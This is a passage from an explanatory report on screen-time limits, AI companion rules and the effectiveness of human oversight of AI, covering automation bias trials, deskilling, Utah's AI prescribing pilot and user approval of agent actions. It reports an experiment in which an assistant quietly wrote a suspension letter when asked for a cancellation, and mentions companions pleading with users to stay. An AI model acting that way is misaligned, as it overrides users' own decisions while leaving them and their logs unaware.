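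Changing how the screen looks may help too. In *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (2023), a field experiment with 112 people, turning phones to greyscale immediately cut the time people spent on them. A grey screen makes the whole session a little less attractive, without prompting people to stop at a particular moment as a time limit does.

### TikTok's default for teenagers

Defaults can reach people who would never look for a limit. In 2019, a bill in the US Senate proposed a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media, which users could change. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a weaker version, a default limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. Teenagers can easily bypass it or turn it off.

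TikTok's time limit made almost no difference to how long teenagers used the app, according to company documents that accidentally became public in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that when TikTok tested the prompts in an experiment, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4 percent.

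The documents also suggest that TikTok didn't want a large effect. The complaint alleges that the company planned to revisit the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent, and that an executive approved the feature only if it barely affected the company's main performance measures. TikTok measured success partly by the public trust it gained through media coverage. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) adds that TikTok did not return to the problem after the test. TikTok said the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context.

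The experiment is good evidence that this prompt failed, but it doesn't show that defaults generally fail. When researchers changed people's default search engine to Bing, many left it there, because Bing worked and changing it took effort. Keeping to TikTok's default limit, however, means stopping in the middle of something enjoyable, while dismissing it takes only a moment. A default that closed the app and made teenagers wait two minutes to reopen it might work much better. Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require adjustable default limits, but their experiment tested only limits that people chose to set.

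A default limit of 60 minutes could also lead a teenager who normally watches for half an hour to watch more, if they treat the limit as time to use up.

### Parents and schools

Parents can impose limits that children wouldn't choose. TikTok lets parents set a daily limit of between 40 minutes and two hours. The European Commission doubts that such controls are effective, because parents need time and skill to set them up (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Children whose parents have little time or skill may get the least protection.

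A parent who acts alone may also leave a child out of friends' conversations. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th tries to prevent this by having parents pledge together not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade (about age 14). The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined. The design is a sensible response to a problem that parents can't easily solve alone, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many parents keep their promise or whether their children are better off.

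Schools can change the rules for a whole group of friends at once. By May 2026, at least 37 American states and Washington, D.C. had restricted pupils' phones at school. Louisiana bans possession during the school day, while California and New York require school districts to make their own plans. Pupils can still use their phones after school, so these rules interfere less with autonomy than a general ban.

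Allcott and colleagues cite several recent studies in which restrictions improved pupils' wellbeing, their academic results or both. One of them, by David Figlio and Umut Özek, used pupils' records to study a school phone ban in Florida. Test scores rose in the ban's second year and unexcused absences fell, but suspensions increased at first, especially among Black pupils. A ban's benefits therefore depend partly on how teachers enforce it.

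Other evidence is less favourable. In 2025, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English schools and found that pupils at schools with strict phone rules had no better mental wellbeing than other pupils. They used their phones less at school but not clearly less over the whole day. The study didn't assign rules at random, and schools that already had problems might have been more likely to adopt strict ones. A school rule can still help pupils concentrate in maths lessons, even if it doesn't change their phone use at night.

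### China's gaming limits

China has imposed the strictest limits on play. In November 2019, it restricted players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, it tightened the rules to allow only one hour a day, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used records from Unity, whose software many mobile games run on. The data covered seven billion hours of play on 2.4 billion game profiles. The study counted a profile as a heavy player's in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days.

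| | 11 weeks before | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 rules: heavy players | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| 2019 rules: average weekly play | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 rules: heavy players | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 rules: average weekly play | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Heavy play rose slightly after both changes, but the rules may not have caused the increase. In 2019, heavy play rose by similar or larger amounts in many countries without such rules, including Russia and Australia. The researchers had also decided beforehand to treat an effect as important only if the odds of heavy play doubled or halved. After the 2019 rules, the odds rose by 14%.

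The study's main weakness is that its records mix adults and children. Suppose children accounted for a fifth of all playing time and halved it in 2019. Average play would have fallen by 10 percent if adults had changed nothing. It rose by 7 percent, so adults would have had to play about a fifth more. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because play was rising elsewhere too. The study is strong evidence against a dramatic fall in gaming overall, but weaker evidence about children.

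A survey of 459 rural Chinese adolescents suggests the opposite. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed them for a year from September 2021. Weekly play fell from 3.5 hours to 2.6 among those with high scores for smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 hours to 2.4 among the rest. But the study had no comparison group, and the adolescents reported their own playing time, so they could have hidden illegal play. The first survey also took place just as the stricter rules began, so it didn't clearly measure play before them. And people chosen for high addiction scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

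Yang and colleagues mention that children get around the rules by using a parent's identity card, getting a relative to pass the facial recognition check, or borrowing or buying an adult's account. They also cite evidence that children turn to short videos when they can't play games. Limiting one product may therefore shift children's time to another that is no easier to leave.

From 2011, South Korea had a milder rule that barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. It repealed the rule in 2021 after deciding that it was outdated and largely ineffective.

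### Australia's minimum age

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Parents can't consent on a child's behalf, and companies, not families, face the penalties.

In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. This shows that companies acted on a large scale, but not how many children left, because one child may have several accounts, and some children may have opened new ones with a false age or watched videos without logging in. To judge the benefit, researchers need to know what happened to children's sleep, mood and friendships, and how they spent the time instead.

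The ban could break the collective trap of staying on a platform because friends are there, if most of a child's friends leave too. It also takes platforms away from children who use them well, such as a gay teenager in a small town who has found friends online. Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear whether no use at all is better for young people than unregulated use. Narrower rules target the platforms' design, such as New York State's ban on algorithmic feeds for under-18s without parental consent, or the hard daily cap in Meta's proposed settlement with American states.

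### Break reminders for companions

Lawmakers have begun to apply similar ideas to AI companions, mostly through reminders. The table compares three laws with the policy of one company, Character.AI.

| Rule | Who it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users of AI companions | A reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human |
| California, since January 2026 | Users known to be minors | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
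| China, since July 15, 2026 | Users of companion-style AI services | A reminder after two hours |
| Character.AI, since November 2025 | Users under 18 | No open-ended conversations with characters |

No randomised trial seems to have tested periodic break reminders in a companion app. The closest evidence is discouraging. TikTok's prompts cut teenagers' use by a minute and a half, the message in the one sec app had no effect, and a banner saying that a chatbot was AI didn't change how understood people felt. None of these tests involved people who were attached to a companion, so a reminder might affect them differently.

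A reminder that appears after two or three hours will also reach few people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user of ChatGPT averaged less than half an hour a day. Users of dedicated companion apps may talk for much longer, but they would still see the reminder only in extremely long sessions. Someone who talks for forty minutes every night instead of calling a friend would not see it.

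Companies might improve the reminders by adding a button that ends the conversation, since the option to back out had the strongest effect in the phone app one sec. The companion would also have to let the user leave, because a plea to stay could undo the reminder's effect. Researchers could test this reminder against a plain one with heavy users, measuring both how long they talked and how upset they felt.

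Character.AI went beyond reminders and announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month. It was facing lawsuits from parents who blamed its chatbots for their children's deaths or self-harm. In the meantime, it capped these chats at two hours a day and gradually lowered the cap. The ban protects children from an influence that a reminder might not weaken, but it ends relationships some of them relied on. It works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and children who want a companion can look for one elsewhere.

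### When a companion disappears

Around the time China's rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom agents from Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's most popular assistants. These agents were characters that users could create. Users who had spent months shaping a character lost it, and a general assistant may not replace it.

The best evidence on such losses, including the Replika users' sad posts, comes from products that changed or closed for other reasons. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, surveyed users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. People who post online or answer a survey about a loss are probably more upset than the average user, so these studies can't show how common serious distress is.

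The distress also doesn't prove that a withdrawal was wrong. People can grieve for a relationship that was bad for them, and some users might feel better after a few months, but nobody has followed enough of them to know. Experiments in which people left Facebook are a poor guide, because participants had agreed to leave, knew when they could return and still had their friends.

For adults, a sudden withdrawal is also hard to defend on grounds of autonomy. Unlike a commitment device, which helps people keep to their own decision, a closure decides for them, including those who valued the companion and had their use under control. Notice would let users say goodbye, save their conversations and arrange other support, but it might also prolong their distress or lead them to talk to the companion for longer in the final weeks. A company that has to withdraw a companion anyway could test whether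 notice helps by randomly varying how much users get and checking on them afterwards.

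## Whether human oversight keeps people in charge

Unlike time limits, which restrict how long people use a product, human oversight lets them keep using it but gives somebody the power to check, correct or stop what the AI does. It keeps people in charge only if the overseer can recognise a mistake and is willing to act on it. Otherwise the AI makes the decision, even if a person formally approves it.

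### What an overseer needs

A "human in the loop" may be a user who checks an assistant's answer before relying on it, a professional who approves a decision about somebody else, or a parent or crisis worker who watches over a vulnerable user. All three need the same five things, but they tend to lack different ones.

| | User checking an assistant | Professional approving a decision | Parent or crisis worker |
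|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows enough to spot a wrong answer | Could make the decision unaided | Can tell danger from an ordinary bad day |
| Time | Has to spend some of the time the assistant saved | Needs long enough on each case | Has to be available when trouble starts |
| Information | Needs sources or a way to test the answer | Needs evidence besides the AI's advice | Needs some view of private conversations |
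| Authority | Usually complete | Must be able to overrule the AI without penalty | Shrinks as a child grows up |
| Reason to disagree | Bears the cost of mistakes | Often answers for delays more than for errors | Cares about the person, but may fear a quarrel |

They also protect different people. Users who check an answer protect their own autonomy, but a defendant depends on how carefully a judge examines a risk score and can't make the judge look harder.

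### Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably.

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Letting officials overrule the algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often reject algorithms' advice, but frequently do so to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing.

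Automation bias means relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. A person may follow bad advice, or may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Meaningful oversight is supposed to prevent this by having reviewers understand the algorithm and consider all the evidence themselves. But explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

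Green's larger worry is that oversight rules make faulty algorithms look safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose them to front-line staff who have little power over them. He would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve it.

One reply is that much of the evidence comes from people with little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker signs of automation bias, and four more found none. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's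 errors.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to hear their circumstances and take responsibility for the decision. Green agrees that individual judgement matters but doubts that a reviewer adds much of it, because people start giving more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. The reply gives a good reason to want human judgement, but it doesn't show that a final approval step provides it.

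### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and is right a fraction *a* of the time. A reviewer catches a fraction *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of its correct decisions. Then:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer raises accuracy only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, and a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer has to catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn correct decisions. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but overturns a tenth of the correct decisions lowers accuracy to 86 percent. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. A reviewer who once raised accuracy can therefore lower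 it after the AI improves. But the formula treats all errors alike, and preventing one fatal mistake may be worth overturning many correct decisions.

Experimental results fit this arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People usually made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

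| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, working together produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone where people were better, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better.

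One of the studies in the 2024 analysis shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying photos of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

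Pairs also did better in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the comparison between pairs and the better of the person or the AI alone uses only 171 results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

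Doctors have also had difficulty getting the most out of a strong model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the rest 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But written cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts.

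These comparisons require an agreed right answer, so they provide little evidence about decisions such as whether to move abroad or have a child, where a good answer depends on the user's own values. A user who overrules a well-informed assistant on such a decision may be exercising autonomy rather than making an error.

### Missing the AI's mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest trial of automation bias covered here, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. All the workers had to mark wrong figures, and half also had to enter the correct ones.

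The extra work made people correct fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other group. Bengio and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of automation bias. It does show that a little effort discourages people from disagreeing with an AI, but in this case they were no less accurate overall.

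People in the trial caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Among the workers who had answered an earlier survey, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. Everyone saw figures presented as an AI's, so the trial can't show how people would have done without them.

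Experts also follow wrong advice, at least in simulations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
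|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

Training doctors to use AI critically doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each worked on six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The group given only sound advice scored 84.9 percent, while the group given advice with serious errors planted in half of it scored 73.3 percent. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the doctors in each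 group consulted the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants did include such a group. AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities (cited in Siddique, 2026, *The Competence Shadow*).

However, a person can make the same mistake as an AI without automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to some of the consultations and suggested diagnoses. It raised the share in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62 to 75 percent. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors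 who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time, but doctors who couldn't see it also did so 39 percent of the time. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The doctors without AI had no reference material, which makes the assistant look better by comparison, and the researchers had ties to the company that makes it.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. They found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors didn't just copy the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

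### Keeping the skill to check

Overseers may also get worse at a task once an AI does much of it. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations done without the AI, some before and some after its introduction.

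Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A six-point drop means doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, and missed adenomas can lead to deaths.

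The study is observational. The researchers took account of patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and workloads or staffing may have changed. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had merely become less attentive when the AI was off, a problem that might pass quickly.

Other research suggests that using AI may not erode doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The benefit of using AI is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that AI increased detection in randomised trials, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the effect. A clinic can check whether its own doctors are losing skill by regularly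 switching the AI off and comparing their detection rates.

### Remedies and their costs

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by having them record their own answer before they see its advice. Siddique makes a theoretical case for this in safety engineering, arguing that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards spend most of their effort checking that list, look less for missing hazards, and doubt themselves when they find one.

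Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer working alone finds 60 percent of hazards, an AI finds 50 percent, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 80 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). If reading the AI's list first lowers the engineer's own detection rate to 30 percent, together they find 65 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). Nobody has measured how large this loss is in practice.

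Cognitive forcing takes time, and people dislike the extra effort. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, but that participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. A company that optimises for satisfaction would probably remove those designs. Cognitive forcing also makes little sense for a user who wants a quick translation of a menu.

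A reliance drill tests whether staff still notice when the AI is wrong. A hospital might insert known errors into the AI's advice and see who catches them. The drill gives staff practice with failures that are otherwise rare, and a reason to stay alert. But it takes working time, and the hospital has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient. Bengio and colleagues warn that making people work without AI gives up some of its benefits, and that people delegate to AI because it is convenient.

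Holding overseers accountable gives them a reason to disagree, but the effect depends on what they are held accountable for. Reviewers punished only for errors they let through will overturn too many correct decisions, and those punished only for delays will approve everything. If reviewers have two minutes per case, holding them responsible mostly protects whoever set the quota, as Green fears.

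A warning about the particular case may take less effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it with planted errors. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. But doctors may come to rely on the light, and if all the models make the same mistake, a green light will make it harder to catch.

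### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and doctors' oversight loosens in stages:

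1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

Approval in advance can prevent harm to the patient concerned, while a later review can only correct it. Sampling mainly protects future patients by showing whether the system as a whole is going wrong.

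The small number of patients also limits what the reviews can reveal. Suppose one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such case is 61 percent, so a clean first stage would be weak evidence of safety. For all 500 patients, the chance falls to 8 percent, but if doctors catch only half of the errors, the chance that they find none rises to 29 percent. Planting a few errors would show how many the doctors miss.

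Doctors also need information that the AI didn't select. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, a doctor who reads only the answers she gave the AI can't catch the mistake. Starting with mild treatments is sensible because most errors will do limited harm. A major update to the AI ought to restart the count, since the first 500 cases would be evidence about a different system.

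Utah had already approved a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents the pilot as a way to reduce doctors' workload and widen access to care. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a renewal costs patients $4 and that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 percent. Sampling at that rate would leave about nine in ten faulty renewals unreviewed.

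In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Green's proposal would have required the state to settle such concerns publicly before the pilot could start.

### What approval means with AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps, such as booking a trip or changing a company's software, and may ask its user to approve some of the steps. Approval gives the user control only if they understand what will happen and would sometimes say no. If an agent asks fifty times a day and the right answer is nearly always yes, users have good reason to stop reading the requests.

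*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows how users can approve something other than what they asked for. In an experiment, 360 people told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an arrangement. In one version, the assistant relied on what it had learned about the user earlier and wrote a letter suspending the arrangement instead. Of the people who received this letter, 75 percent sent it, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel.

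Many of the others may have decided that a suspension was a good idea, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. But the assistant, not the user, made the change, and a log would show only a completed task and an approving click. When the assistant openly resisted the request in another version, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent matched what they had asked for. Open refusal is more annoying than a quiet substitution, but it leaves users better able to insist on their own decision.

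Agents could therefore ask less often and more clearly. A user could set firm limits in advance, such as a spending cap, and approve only actions that are costly or hard to undo. Each request could show the exact message or payment and any departure from the user's instructions. Users would then judge a few important choices instead of many trivial ones, but nobody has shown how well this works over months of everyday use.

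Even a careful user can't reject an influence they never see. If an agent offers three flights, the user can compare them but doesn't know which others it left out. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry that large platforms will control most agents and use them to favour their own products or those of advertisers. An agent that remembers years of conversations would also be hard to leave, because a replacement would know much less about the user.

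One proposal is to build "agent advocates", which would act only for the user, as a lawyer acts for a client. They could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. The proposal depends on public access to computing power and independent AI models, shared technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking rival agents.

This would remove a conflict of interest that an approval button can't fix. It wouldn't make agents competent, and a loyal agent can still misread its user, as the assistant that wrote the suspension letter may have done. Somebody would also have to pay for it. The paper argues for a direction but doesn't test a product, so the benefit to users is still a prediction.

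### Watching over children and vulnerable adults

Parental controls give oversight to someone other than the user. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if trained reviewers think the teenager may be in serious danger. Parents can't normally read the conversations.

No randomised trial seems to have tested whether controls like these make teenagers safer. The European Commission has doubts about TikTok's controls because they take time and skill to set up, and those doubts probably apply here too. A teenager can also avoid the controls by opening another account or using a different chatbot.

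Alerts can also be mostly false, because emergencies are rare among a chatbot's users. Bengio and colleagues cite company data in which about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. If software detected 90 percent of such cases and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everybody else, it would flag 630 people in crisis and about 10,000 who are not among every million users. Only 6 percent of its alerts would be correct.

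Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms if they have enough time, but they see only a conversation and don't know the person. A mistaken alert may teach a teenager to stop confiding in anyone. Even a correct alert could be dangerous for a teenager who is afraid of a parent, so crisis staff need the authority to contact someone other than that parent.

Oversight should also vary with a person's abilities, since it can restrict people who don't need it. Meng and colleagues studied older adults with cognitive impairment and found that conflicts between safety and autonomy became less visible as impairment worsened, because people were less able to notice or resist restrictions. Carers therefore can't take a lack of complaints as consent.

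Meng and colleagues refer to the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with disabilities should be free to take reasonable risks like everyone else. The same idea applies to teenagers, who need some practice making their own decisions before they turn 18. A parent might read a nine-year-old's conversations, set only the hours for a fourteen-year-old, and keep only the emergency alert for a seventeen-year-old. Utah similarly loosens its oversight as evidence about the AI accumulates, but parents would do so because the child has grown more capable.
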